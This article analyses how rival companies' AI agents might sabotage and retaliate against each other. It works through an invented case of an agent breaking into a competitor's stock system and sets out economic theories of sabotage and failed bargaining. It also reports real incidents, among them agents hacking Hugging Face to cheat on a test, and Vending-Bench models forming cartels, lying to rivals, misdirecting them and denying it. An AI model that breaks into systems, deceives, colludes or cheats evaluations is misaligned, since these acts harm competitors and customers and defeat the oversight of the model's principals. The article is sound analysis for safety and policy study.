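# AI-versus-AI conflict between companies: what sabotage and escalation between rival firms' agents would require

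## What a conflict between firms' AI agents would be, and the six conditions it needs

Companies increasingly hand work to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps and can act through tools such as email, payments or a computer terminal. If two competing firms both use agents, those agents may bid for the same customers and suppliers. A conflict between them would be an exchange of damaging acts in which software carries out most of the attacks and most of the responses. Nobody has publicly documented such a conflict between companies, so an invented case is the easiest way to introduce the idea.

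Marlow and Penrose are online shops that sell coffee machines. Each has an agent that sets prices, deals with suppliers and maintains the website. Marlow's managers have told their agent to increase the company's market share by the end of the year. In late November, Marlow's agent finds that an old stock-keeping program on Penrose's site accepts a default password. It logs in and sets the recorded stock of Penrose's six best-selling machines to zero. Penrose's site shows those machines as sold out all weekend, and some of the customers go to Marlow instead.

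Marlow is the agent's principal, the company the agent acts for. A third company, the model provider, trained the agent's underlying model and serves it over the internet, quite possibly to Penrose as well. Marlow gave its agent passwords to Marlow's own systems and meant it to stay there. An agent's containment is the set of technical limits that keep it inside its intended systems. Here the containment was too weak, because nothing stopped the agent from trying a password somewhere else.

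The agent was also misaligned if it pursued something other than what its principal or developer intended. If Marlow's managers assumed it would win a larger share through better prices and service, it was misaligned with them. If they would have been quietly pleased with what it did, it was misaligned only with the provider, assuming the provider meant to build a law-abiding model.

Instructions as loose as Marlow's are realistic. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey written for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give the example of an order to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. They compare the problem with such orders to the problem with contracts. An employer can't write down everything an employee must not do, and developers face the same limit with agents, so an agent may optimise something that neither its developer nor its user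 intended.

### From hard competition to escalation

Breaking into the stock records is only one of the things that Marlow's agent might do about Penrose. The possibilities form a rough ladder:

1. Hard but lawful competition: the agent matches every price cut at Penrose within seconds and goes a pound lower.
2. Deception in dealings: it tells a supplier that a rival supplier has offered better terms, when no such offer exists.
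3. Collusion, in which competitors restrain competition with or without an explicit agreement: both agents stop undercutting each other, and prices drift up.
4. Raising rivals' costs, or gaining an advantage by making a competitor's supplies, customers or operations more expensive: Marlow's agent signs the cheapest courier for heavy parcels to an exclusive contract.
5. Covert sabotage, meaning deliberate damage to a rival's product, systems, data or operations: the agent zeroes the stock records.
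6. Automated retaliation: Penrose's agent traces the login to Marlow and, with no person deciding, floods Marlow's checkout with false orders.
7. Escalation: Marlow's agent replies by deleting Penrose's customer accounts, and each answer after that does more harm than the one before.

The rungs can be hard to tell apart. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and later cancels all but one. If an agent did the same with a courier's delivery slots, Penrose would be unable to ship even though the agent hadn't broken into any system. Whether that is sabotage or an aggressive way of raising a rival's costs depends on what the agent was trying to achieve, which its logs may not show.

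Collusion looks out of place on a ladder that leads to sabotage, because it is the opposite outcome of the same rivalry. Suppose each shop earns £10,000 a week when they compete. Each might earn £13,000 if their agents stop undercutting each other, with customers paying the difference, but only £6,000 if the agents break into each other's systems.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a setting where interests partly clash. An outcome is off that frontier if another available outcome would leave at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Two firms trading break-ins fit this definition. Ordinary competition also fits if only the two firms are counted, because collusion would enrich them both. It no longer fits once customers are counted, because they would lose from collusion. Hammond and colleagues accordingly treat collusion between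 market rivals as a failure in its own right. Between firms, then, "conflict" needs a narrower meaning, in which one side does deliberate harm and the other answers in kind.

Collusion between firms' AI agents is much better documented so far than conflict. Hadfield and Koh review studies in which independent pricing algorithms arrived at prices above the competitive level, both in simulated markets and in at least one real one. Even among AI developers, who are rivals themselves, the most prominent complaint about their dealings with one another is that they cooperate too much. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that paying subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026, alleging that they unlawfully agreed to slow down. The suit concerns executives rather than agents, and no court had ruled on the allegation when it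 was filed.

### Three routes to sabotage

Marlow's agent could have reached Penrose's stock records by three different routes, and each calls for a different remedy.

Marlow's managers may have ordered the break-in. In that case, the agent is a tool and is not misaligned with Marlow. The prospect of a lawsuit or prosecution should have deterred the managers.

Alternatively, the agent chose the break-in because it served the goal Marlow had set, and nobody at Marlow asked for it or knew about it. Making agents more faithful to their principals does not entirely remove this danger, since, as Hammond and colleagues stress, agents that are each aligned with their own principal can still fight if the principals' interests diverge. This case can also be hard to distinguish from ordered sabotage. A manager who sets an impossible target and asks no questions has ordered nothing, and some firms might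 come to like that arrangement because the law may treat him leniently. Hadfield and Koh point out that conventional agency rules hold a principal liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority, and that few legal regimes impose liability for what a person could not foresee.

The last possibility is an agent with goals of its own, such as one whose training left it with a tendency to disable competing agents wherever it meets them. It would not be acting to gain market share, and Marlow might suffer along with Penrose. This route has the least evidence behind it, though there is evidence that training can instil dispositions nobody asked for. Hadfield and Koh cite a model that researchers had fine-tuned to insert security holes into code, and which then also advised a user with marital troubles to try hiring an assassin. That is alarming, but such a disposition is far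 from a stable goal that an agent would pursue across weeks of work.

### The six conditions

Whichever route applies, several conditions must hold before an agent can sabotage a rival, and more before the sabotage grows into a conflict.

The first condition is that rival firms have to give their agents wide *authority* and the means to use it, such as passwords, a budget, and permission to act without human approval. An agent that only drafts emails for a person to send can do little harm. Hammond and colleagues noted in early 2025 that groups of agents were already trading million-dollar assets, though they called such deployments relatively rare.

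The agent must also have a *motive*, meaning that harming the rival serves the agent's goal, which may differ from the firm's. Much depends on how the agent's goal is worded. An agent that pursues market share gains whenever Penrose loses a sale, even if the customer buys nothing, whereas one that pursues profit gains only if the customer then buys from Marlow.

*Ability* means that the agent can damage a defended organisation, and the defences make this condition hard to meet. In an Anthropic experiment described in Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), rival agents killed one another's processes, but the experimenters had already put them all on the same computer system. To reach a competitor's systems, an agent would normally have to get past access controls that someone else runs, most of which are stronger than a default password.

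The next condition is *control failure*, which means that neither the firm nor the model provider prevents or halts the act. The firm can limit permissions, require approvals and watch the logs; the provider can train the model to refuse and can cut off a customer's access. *‘Significant loss of control’*, in the Hindustan Times, reports a United Nations scientific panel's definition of "loss of control" as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Control failure is a weaker condition, because it can occur even when humans are able to stop the system. Marlow's managers could have switched their agent off at any point in the weekend, but none of them looked. If managers ordered the act, the firm's own supervision is no safeguard, and the failure is that the law did not deter them.

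Providers may also find it hard to foresee problems. In an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva observe that no framework requires or enables AI laboratories to test how their agents behave towards other laboratories' agents. A model could therefore pass every test its maker runs and still behave badly when it interacts with a competitor's model.

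Those four conditions make a single act of sabotage possible. A conflict also needs an *automated response*, in which the victim's agents detect the harm, establish who did it, and act against the attacker. The SIPRI essay contains a scenario for states that carries over easily to firms, though it is a conjecture that no experiment supports. In it, an attacking agent learns that bolder attacks get further, a defending agent learns that active defence works better than passive defence, and each escalates in response to the other unless people step in.

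Attribution, or establishing who carried out a harmful act, is probably the hardest condition to meet. When Cable, Chiu and colleagues traced months of suspicious web traffic in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), they could link only some of it to agents that earlier investigators had attributed to OpenAI. Victims have often had to wait for the developer to tell them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive says OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. An agent that retaliates within minutes will sometimes be guessing who attacked, and if Penrose's agent guesses wrong, it starts a second conflict, this time with a bystander.

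The sixth condition is *failure to settle*, meaning that no truce, manager, provider or court ends the exchange. Hammond and colleagues name two familiar causes of costly conflict: uncertainty about what the other side will do and the inability to make believable promises. Software agents might be better at making such promises. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical work in which agents that can read each other's source code cooperate in a one-off game where purely self-interested players would betray each other, though Marlow seems unlikely to give Penrose its agent's code. But using agents can also make settling harder, because a principal often does better in a negotiation by sending someone less desperate to agree, and firms can choose an agent's stubbornness more freely than a human negotiator's. If both shops choose stubborn agents, they may destroy the gains they were bargaining over.

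The six conditions are harder to meet together than they look, because a counter-attack is itself an act of sabotage. Penrose's agent needs its own authority, motive and ability, and Penrose and its provider have to fail to stop it. If each shop's agent had a one-in-a-hundred chance of carrying out an attack, and the two chances were independent, both would do so once in ten thousand. The chances may well not be independent, though. Hadfield and Koh warn that firms could be running copies of the same agent, whose mistakes would then coincide, so whatever let Marlow's agent break in might be present in Penrose's as well. But a provider that serves both shops is the only party that could see both sides of the exchange and shut it down.

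### The record to December 2026

Searches of the news up to 3 December 2026 found no confirmed case that meets all six conditions. In *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the Associated Press listed notable incidents from July to 23 October. None of these incidents involved an agent damaging a competitor for its own firm's gain, or a victim's agents attacking in return.

The nearest case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The agents had the ability and control over them failed, but they lacked the motive such a conflict needs. By OpenAI's account, they were looking for information to help them cheat on a test, and the head of Hugging Face saw no malicious intent (O'Brien, *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and hacked a rival*, 2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models and defended itself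 with another (BTPM, *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, 2026), but it did not strike back. It then indicated that it would not sue, and a nonprofit with no connection to the breach sued instead (California Political Review, *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, 2026).

A much smaller dispute came closer to an automated response. Joe Thomas, who runs a countertop business in South Carolina, let an agent handle his email and marketing, and Meta suspended his Facebook pages after its systems mistook the agent for an intruder. According to Thomas's account in IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000*, the agent then sent more than 100 messages to politicians, regulators, lawyers and journalists, with little or no help from him, and helped prepare a lawsuit. The agent ran on Meta's platform,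 so Meta was both the model provider and the opponent. But neither side sabotaged the other, the two businesses do not compete, and Thomas got his pages back after a senator's office and a Meta representative became involved.

The lack of a known case is stronger evidence that open escalation hasn't happened than that quiet sabotage hasn't. Two firms whose agents were wrecking each other's systems would struggle to hide it, but a shop whose stock figures went wrong for one weekend would probably blame a software bug, usually correctly. Some people suspected AI when outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the explanations that emerged were a shortage of network capacity, a router installation and a bug.

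## Why firms sabotage and why rivals fight instead of settling: the economic theory

No conflict between firms' agents has been documented, so older theory about people is the best guide to two of the six conditions, motive and failure to settle. Economists have worked out when it is worth damaging a rival, and political scientists have asked why two sides that would both lose by fighting don't make a deal instead. Both theories assume that the parties weigh gains against losses, and it is unclear how well that describes AI agents. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behaved much like the gain-maximising agents of economics textbooks, and other research that casts doubt on whether the models have stable preferences at all.

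### Winning by making the other side lose

*Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989), one of the first economic accounts of sabotage, concerns workers within a firm. It explains why personnel managers like to keep salaries close together, even though the best workers may resent it. When a firm rewards workers by comparing them with each other, a worker can get ahead by doing more or by making a colleague do less. A wider pay gap makes both more tempting, so narrowing the gap reduces sabotage but also reduces effort.

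*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) surveys the research that followed. One of its examples is Microsoft under Steve Ballmer, which ranked its employees against one another. An engineer there reported that people openly sabotaged their colleagues' efforts, and withholding information was a common method. Chowdhury and Gürtler call this sabotage because the saboteur expects to gain from it. Someone who harms a rival out of spite, or to punish a breach of the rules, may do the same damage without expecting to gain.

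Wording an AI agent's goal as a ranking can recreate Lazear's problem. If Marlow's managers tell their agent to finish the year with more profit than Penrose, reducing Penrose's profit by a pound helps as much as raising Marlow's by a pound. Managers who think in rankings could easily write the goal that way without noticing that it encourages sabotage.

People respond to these incentives. When Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams fielded more attackers but also more defenders, and committed more fouls. When judo changed its rules in 2009 so that a fighter could commit one obstructive act without penalty, such acts became more common. In most laboratory experiments, a bigger gap between the rewards for winning and losing led to more sabotage, although in one, people sabotaged each other even when only their rank was at stake.

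The evidence from sport is decent support for the theory, but it is weak evidence about companies. A footballer fouls in front of a referee and a crowd, whereas a firm that breaks into a competitor's systems tries to leave no record. This is why Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies outside sport.

The theory also predicts that contestants will target the strongest rival, because in a contest with one winner, beating that rival usually means beating everyone. In judo, lower-ranked fighters used obstructive tactics more, and used them more against higher-ranked opponents. Close contests seem to attract more sabotage too. In British horse racing, handicaps that made the horses more even also made jockeys more likely to impede one another. If competing firms become more alike because they all rent similar AI models, the temptation to sabotage would, if anything, grow.

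### The deterrence calculation

In Chowdhury and Gürtler's model, sabotage raises a contestant's chance of winning the prize and also raises its costs, which include the effort of hiding the act and any punishment. A single act therefore pays when

Δp × V > c + q × F

Here Δp is the increase in the chance of winning, V is the value of the prize, c is the cost of carrying out and hiding the act, q is the chance that someone proves who did it, and F is the penalty.

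Suppose Marlow and Penrose are competing to be a hotel chain's only supplier of coffee machines, and the contract is worth £100 million to the winner. Disrupting Penrose's website while the chain is trying it out would raise Marlow's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, a gain worth £5 million on average. If the fine is £50 million and the chance of detection is 30%, the expected fine is £15 million, far more than Marlow stands to gain. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected fine is only £2.5 million, and the disruption is profitable as long as it costs less than another £2.5 million to carry out. To deter Marlow at 5% through the fine alone, a court would have to raise it to £100 million, the full value of the contract.

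The hotel chain could also punish Marlow by taking the contract away. That works well on a front-runner, which has a lot to lose. If sabotage raised Marlow's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, it wouldn't be worthwhile once the chance of detection passed about 9%, even if the act cost nothing. The same penalty wouldn't deter a long shot whose chance rises from 5% to 10% until the chance of detection reached 50%.

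AI agents could change several terms in this calculation, most simply the cost of carrying out the disruption. If Marlow had to pay a team of hackers £3 million, the total at a 5% chance of detection would be £5.5 million, and the disruption wouldn't be worth doing. If an agent could do it for £100,000, the total would fall to £2.6 million and the disruption would be worth doing, even if the law and the odds of detection stayed the same. Hammond and colleagues warn that if AI's offensive cyber abilities grow faster than defences, this sort of conflict could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect.

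The effect of speed is less clear. An agent can make many small intrusions where a human team would make one, but each leaves evidence. Suppose the five points come from ten separate acts, each with an independent 5% chance of detection. Investigators then have about a 40% chance of tracing at least one, which makes the expected fine £20 million. A fast agent that doesn't track how many intrusions it has made could therefore make a profitable crime very unprofitable.

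The chance of detection probably matters most, because it multiplies the whole penalty, and agents can again either raise or lower it. A victim may struggle to connect an anonymous agent to a company. But the firm and the model provider often keep logs of an agent's instructions and actions, whereas human conspirators can agree to put nothing in writing. Whether agents make sabotage safer for the saboteur depends a good deal on how long those logs are kept and who can demand to see them.

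This assumes that whoever decides on the sabotage cares about the fine, but Marlow's agent may not. If its goal is market share by 31 December, a fine in March doesn't affect that goal, so only the cost of carrying out the sabotage remains on the right-hand side of the inequality. A fine large enough to frighten Marlow's managers would then work only by making them restrict the agent or give it a goal that counts legal losses. People also suffer psychologically when they sabotage others, which Chowdhury and Gürtler include among the costs. The nearest equivalent in an agent is whatever reluctance its provider trained into it.

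### Two rivals or many

Sabotage gets less attractive as the number of competitors grows, because damaging one rival helps everyone else in the contest, while only the saboteur spends resources on it. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, showed this for lobbying and called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon.

Suppose an attack costs Marlow £3 million in effort and expected penalties, and cuts Penrose's chance of winning the hotel contract by ten percentage points. If Marlow and Penrose are the only bidders, Marlow gains all ten points, worth £10 million. If there are six equal bidders, the five other than Penrose share the ten points. Marlow gains two points, worth £2 million, and so loses money on the attack, while the other four bidders gain £8 million between them without paying anything. Improving its own bid would have helped Marlow against all five rivals.

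There is little direct evidence for this effect. The one experiment on contest size that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe found no effect, but each act of sabotage in it hurt every opponent, so there were no bystanders to benefit.

That design may resemble the situation of AI agents more closely than it seems to. Competing shops often run the same stock-keeping software, and an agent that finds a flaw in it could damage five competitors with little more effort than it takes to damage one. The protection Konrad describes would then mostly disappear, though Marlow would be an obvious suspect as the only shop still open. Where only a handful of companies compete for the lead, as in frontier AI development, there is little of this protection even without a shared flaw.

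### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can hurt a competitor without a break-in, for example by raising its costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive a competitor out. A firm that uses predatory pricing gives up profit from the start, and if it is large, it loses money faster than its smaller victim. The payoff comes later, if it comes at all. A firm that raises its competitor's costs doesn't have to wait for the competitor to close. The competitor soon sells less, and the firm can take its customers or raise its own prices straight away.

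Salop and Scheffman's examples of ways to raise a rival's costs include getting suppliers to boycott a shop, signing distributors to exclusive contracts, and supporting a product standard that a big firm can easily afford to meet but that would ruin a small one. An advertising race can also raise a rival's costs if the less efficient advertiser has to spend more to keep up.

Many of these actions also cost the firm that takes them, so they wrote down a condition for profit. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. An action is profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge, at its existing output, by more than it raises that firm's own average cost. The price rises by

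ΔM ÷ (1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

where ΔM is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), σ is the dominant firm's market share, and ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers and small firms respond to a change in price.

Suppose Marlow has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, so the divisor is 2. If Marlow's exclusive deal with the cheapest courier adds £4 to the small shops' cost of supplying each machine, the market price rises by £2. The deal is profitable if it adds less than £2 to Marlow's own average cost. If customers are more sensitive to price and ε is 3, the price rises by only £1, so the deal is profitable only if it adds less than £1 to Marlow's average cost.

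The same reasoning applies to sabotage. A fault that slows Penrose's warehouse by an hour a day also raises its costs, and Marlow would benefit even if Penrose never came close to bankruptcy. A saboteur can therefore gain from damage small enough to pass for bad luck. But firms that have many lawful ways to hurt each other may seldom need sabotage. An agent that can sign the courier, for example, has less reason to break into the warehouse.

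### Why fighting is a puzzle

Suppose sabotage is profitable and Penrose finds out. The two firms could still stop there. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most explanations of war show why a state might expect to gain from fighting, but not why the two states didn't agree on the likely result beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting.

Suppose Marlow and Penrose both want business worth 100. If they fight, Marlow has a 0.6 probability of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 in costs. Marlow can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it should accept any deal that gives it more than 50. Penrose can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so it should accept any deal that gives Marlow less than 70. Both firms therefore do better than fighting with any split that gives Marlow between 50 and 70, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range. If the stake is 1 and Marlow's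 chance of winning is p, the range runs from p minus Marlow's cost to p plus Penrose's cost.

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as their combined costs of fighting, so AI agents that make sabotage cheaper also narrow the range. If agents cut each side's cost from 10 to 2, the range shrinks to between 58 and 62. Deals are still possible, but there are fewer of them, and a smaller mistake is enough for the two sides to miss them all.

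Fearon's result assumes that neither side prefers a gamble to a sure payoff of the same average value, that the stake can be divided, and that each side has some true probability of winning, even if nobody knows it. He thought these assumptions were mild for states, and they are probably mild for firms too. An agent with a badly designed goal could break the first one. If it gets credit only for ending the year in first place, an even split is worthless to it and a gamble is worth taking.

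### Three reasons why bargains fail

Private information was one of Fearon's two main answers to the puzzle. Suppose Penrose puts Marlow's chance of winning at 0.3 instead of 0.6. Penrose now expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a fight, so it will offer Marlow at most 40. Marlow still wants at least 50, so no deal is possible. This happens whenever the two firms' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 by an amount greater than the combined cost of fighting as a share of the stake. Here the estimates, 0.6 and 0.7, exceed 1 by 0.3, and the combined cost is 0.2 of the stake. If fighting cost each side only 2, an excess of just over 0.04 would be enough to prevent a deal.

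Marlow could tell Penrose how strong it is, but Penrose has no reason to believe the claim, because a weak Marlow would say the same thing to get a better deal. Fearon argues that this incentive to bluff is as much a cause of war as ignorance of a rival's strength. The problem is worse in cyber conflict, because if Marlow proved its strength by revealing the flaw its agent found in Penrose's systems, Penrose would fix the flaw and Marlow would lose its advantage.

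Fearon's other main answer is a commitment problem, where a deal that both sides would like collapses because one of them would later break it. A shift in power can cause this. Suppose the disputed business is worth 100 this year and 100 next year, and the winner of a fight now would hold it for both. Marlow's chance of winning is 0.6 today but will drop to 0.1 next year, when Penrose gets a much better agent. After subtracting the 10 that a fight costs, Marlow can expect 120 − 10 = 110 from fighting now. If it waits, Penrose can hand over at most the whole 100 this year. Next year Marlow could expect 10 − 10 = 0 from a fight, so Penrose would have no need to give it anything. Marlow therefore attacks now, because waiting would bring it at most 100.

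Both companies would have preferred a deal that gave Marlow 115 and Penrose 85 over the two years to an immediate fight, from which Penrose can expect only 70. But Penrose would have to pay part of Marlow's share next year, when it will no longer need to, and Marlow knows that. AI abilities change quickly enough that such shifts between companies are plausible, though few will be as abrupt as this one.

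Companies, unlike states, have courts that can enforce their contracts, so they should have fewer commitment problems than Fearon's states. This is perhaps the best theoretical reason to expect them to fight less. But a court can't punish a breach that nobody can detect, so a promise not to sabotage each other covertly is hard to enforce. And a deal between competitors to divide up customers may be illegal collusion, in which case neither could sue the other for breaking it.

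A stake that the sides can't divide could also prevent a bargain. Fearon mentions the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War, since only one prince could be king. But he was less convinced by this explanation, because people can usually find a way to divide things when they want to. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Only one shop can win the hotel chain's contract, but the winner could pay the loser or buy some of the machines from it.

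*War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Whether a particular dispute leads to fighting also depends partly on chance, it argues, so the conditions can't fully explain why any single war began. If that holds for companies, the theory can identify pairs of firms at risk of fighting, but forecasts of which pair will fight, and when, deserve little confidence.

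### One misread act

The threat of retaliation can deter sabotage. In experiments that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, victims of sabotage retaliated, and the prospect of this discouraged others from starting. Deterrence works only if victims learn who attacked them and the same players meet again. Even then, one experiment suggests that when players can retaliate against retaliation, the damage may escalate to the worst possible outcome.

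A spiral of retaliation can begin without anyone wanting one. Marlow's and Penrose's agents both follow tit-for-tat, a strategy of starting peacefully and then copying whatever the other side did last time. In week 1 both are peaceful, but an ordinary bug crashes Penrose's website, and Penrose's agent mistakes the crash for an attack.

| Week | Marlow's agent | Penrose's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peaceful | Peaceful, but thinks Marlow attacked |
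| 2 | Peaceful | Attacks |
| 3 | Attacks | Peaceful |
| 4 | Peaceful | Attacks |
| 5 | Attacks | Peaceful |

Each agent retaliates for the previous week's attack, so the pattern continues indefinitely even though neither agent makes another mistake after week 1. A second misreading might restore peace, but it could also leave both agents attacking every week.

A cycle of retaliation eventually ends if the agents sometimes let an apparent attack pass. If each agent retaliates with probability r, one false alarm leads to an average of r ÷ (1 − r) real attacks. That is nine real attacks if the agents let one apparent attack in ten pass, and two if they let one in three pass.

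But a rival can exploit a forgiving agent. If an attack gains Marlow £5 million and Penrose's retaliation costs it £6 million, Penrose has to answer at least five attacks in six to make attacking unprofitable. At that rate, if each answer does the same harm as the last, a false alarm leads to five real attacks on average. If each answer does a fifth more harm than the last, the increase exactly offsets the chance that an attack goes unanswered, since 5/6 × 1.2 = 1, and every further round adds as much expected damage as the one before. The exchange will still end eventually, but the total expected damage has no limit.

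Reducing the number of false alarms would help more than fine-tuning how forgiving an agent is. If an agent waits a day before it retaliates, rather than seconds, someone has time to find the bug. Tit-for-tat also requires an agent to know that today's opponent is the one it met last week, which is difficult with software. In its review of research on preventing collusion between AI agents, *Institutional AI* (2026) cites Idowu and colleagues' list of unsolved problems, which includes attribution and the fluidity of agents' identities. Both problems would hamper retaliation as well.

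### Would capable agents settle?

Hammond and colleagues apply these ideas to AI systems and sort failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. These failures include conflict, which requires agents with different goals, miscoordination, in which agents that share a goal still fail to cooperate, and collusion.

The same two agents could fail in any of these ways. To illustrate miscoordination, the group trained one model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones, then had them make way for an emergency vehicle. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither model had anything to gain from blocking the road. Someone who saw only the result might have mistaken it for deliberate obstruction, and a victim's agent could make the same mistake about a competitor.

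Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can produce these failures. Several correspond to parts of Fearon's theory, with information asymmetries matching private information, and commitment and trust problems matching broken promises. Others fall outside a model of two rational states. For instance, competition may select for aggressive agents, and agents that adapt to one another can fall into feedback loops like the one in the table above.

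Better agents might fight less. Fighting wastes resources, so agents clever enough to see the bargaining range should find a deal inside it. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems could search through more possible agreements than people can, monitor whether each side keeps its word, and act as mediators. In a crisis, such systems might also make fewer errors of judgement, because they can absorb a lot of information quickly and, if they are reliable enough, say accurately how unsure they are. There is some evidence that agents can bargain well. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models' behaviour broadly matched what theory predicts of skilled negotiators, and Claude agents have made truces with one another in an experiment.

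Hammond and colleagues reply that the selfish incentives behind a conflict also lead firms to buy better AI. Marlow may pay for a more capable agent because it wants to beat Penrose, and Penrose will do the same. Delegation could then make a conflict faster and larger without making a deal more likely. They add that agents able to solve human cooperation problems may create harder problems among themselves, much as adults can stop children from fighting and still fight each other.

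Fearon's theory makes this disagreement more precise. He lists three reasons why two sides might disagree about who would win: emotional bias, the complexity of the question, and private information. More skilled agents should help with the first two but not the third, because an agent better at judging strength will probably face an opponent better at hiding it. Commitment problems also remain unless rivals let each other inspect their agents, and intelligence alone won't make them willing to do that.

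Early tests of cooperation were discouraging. Hammond and colleagues describe a benchmark called GovSim, in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. This shows that a model can be fluent enough to discuss a shared problem and still fail to solve it. The figure is a poor guide to present agents, though, because those models date from 2024 or earlier and developers have since released far more capable ones.

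The ability to make binding promises also makes threats more credible. An agent that can bind itself to keep a truce can also bind itself to wreck Penrose's warehouse unless Penrose gives up the hotel contract. If Penrose believes the threat, it may well give way, and the firms will have settled without a fight on terms that reward Marlow for being able to do damage. Hammond and colleagues count this kind of extortion as a form of conflict, and say an agent might carry it out by hacking a system to limit its resources. They also note that commitment can work as a defence, because if Penrose's agent can prove that it never gives in to threats, Marlow's agent has nothing to gain by making one.

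## Market simulations in which AI agents run rival businesses

Simulated markets allow a first test of these theories on AI agents without harming real companies. Much of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, in which several AI models run vending machines side by side. It was created by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests models and lets them run real shops. In the Arena's 2026 rounds, agents fixed prices, lied and broke truces. But they had almost no way to damage each other's businesses directly, so the results are mainly evidence about motive and failure to settle.

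### How the Arena works

The Arena extends the single-player test in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money from a vending machine in San Francisco. The machine's spot costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email and orders stock. When the goods reach its storeroom, it moves them to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, over which the agent has to keep track of what it promised and to whom.

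Andon Labs deliberately made this market difficult. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms once the agent is interested. Deliveries can arrive late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

In the Arena, the competing machines stand in the same place, and customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Economists call this Bertrand competition. Sellers of the same product set their own prices and buyers go to the cheapest, so each seller has a reason to slightly undercut the others until the price is close to cost. Sellers can avoid this only by agreeing not to undercut one another.

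The agents can email their competitors, trade goods with them and send them money. TechFeed reports that in the July round the agents knew their competitors were AI agents but saw only human names, so they couldn't tell which model each competitor was. They could also complain to the management. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint got the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and that the management never intervened.

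In the single-player test, the prompt specifies that only the agent's own bank balance at the end of the year counts. Andon Labs also scores Arena agents individually. TechRepublic instead describes the mission as making more money than the other models. In Lazear's theory, that kind of ranking encourages sabotage. Under either description, an agent gains when customers switch from a rival's machine to its own.

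### Cartels from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026, competed against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model. It organised a cartel, and Inc. quotes an email in which it told one rival about its arrangement with another. The price of bottled water rose to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Opus 4.6 also sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. It deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied having done so several simulated months later.

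Sending rivals to bad suppliers was the act closest to sabotage in that round. It earned Opus 4.6 no money directly and could benefit it only by hurting the other businesses. Because it cost nothing beyond an email, any rise in the price Opus 4.6 could charge was a gain, so it would easily meet Salop and Scheffman's condition for profit.

The next model, Opus 4.7, behaved in much the same way and lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 told suppliers the truth about the prices it was paying and refunded every customer who received a faulty item, while Opus 4.7 refunded none. However, GPT-5.5 did take part in price cartels in that round.

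Andon Labs found less price-fixing by Opus 4.8 than by earlier Claude models, and none of the deception or power-seeking it had reported in them. In one run where Opus 4.8 did collude, it considered whether another agent might report it, decided that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate prices, and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened price wars against agents that dropped below the agreed prices, and reminded one of them that Opus 4.8 and its ally had far larger reserves.

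In June, Andon Labs ran Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 against Fable 5, another Anthropic model. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that only Fable 5 proposed collusion over five games. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 refused them. Collusion takes at least two participants, so a model's record depends on which models it competes against. Without Fable 5's invitations, Opus 4.8 might have looked entirely honest in those games.

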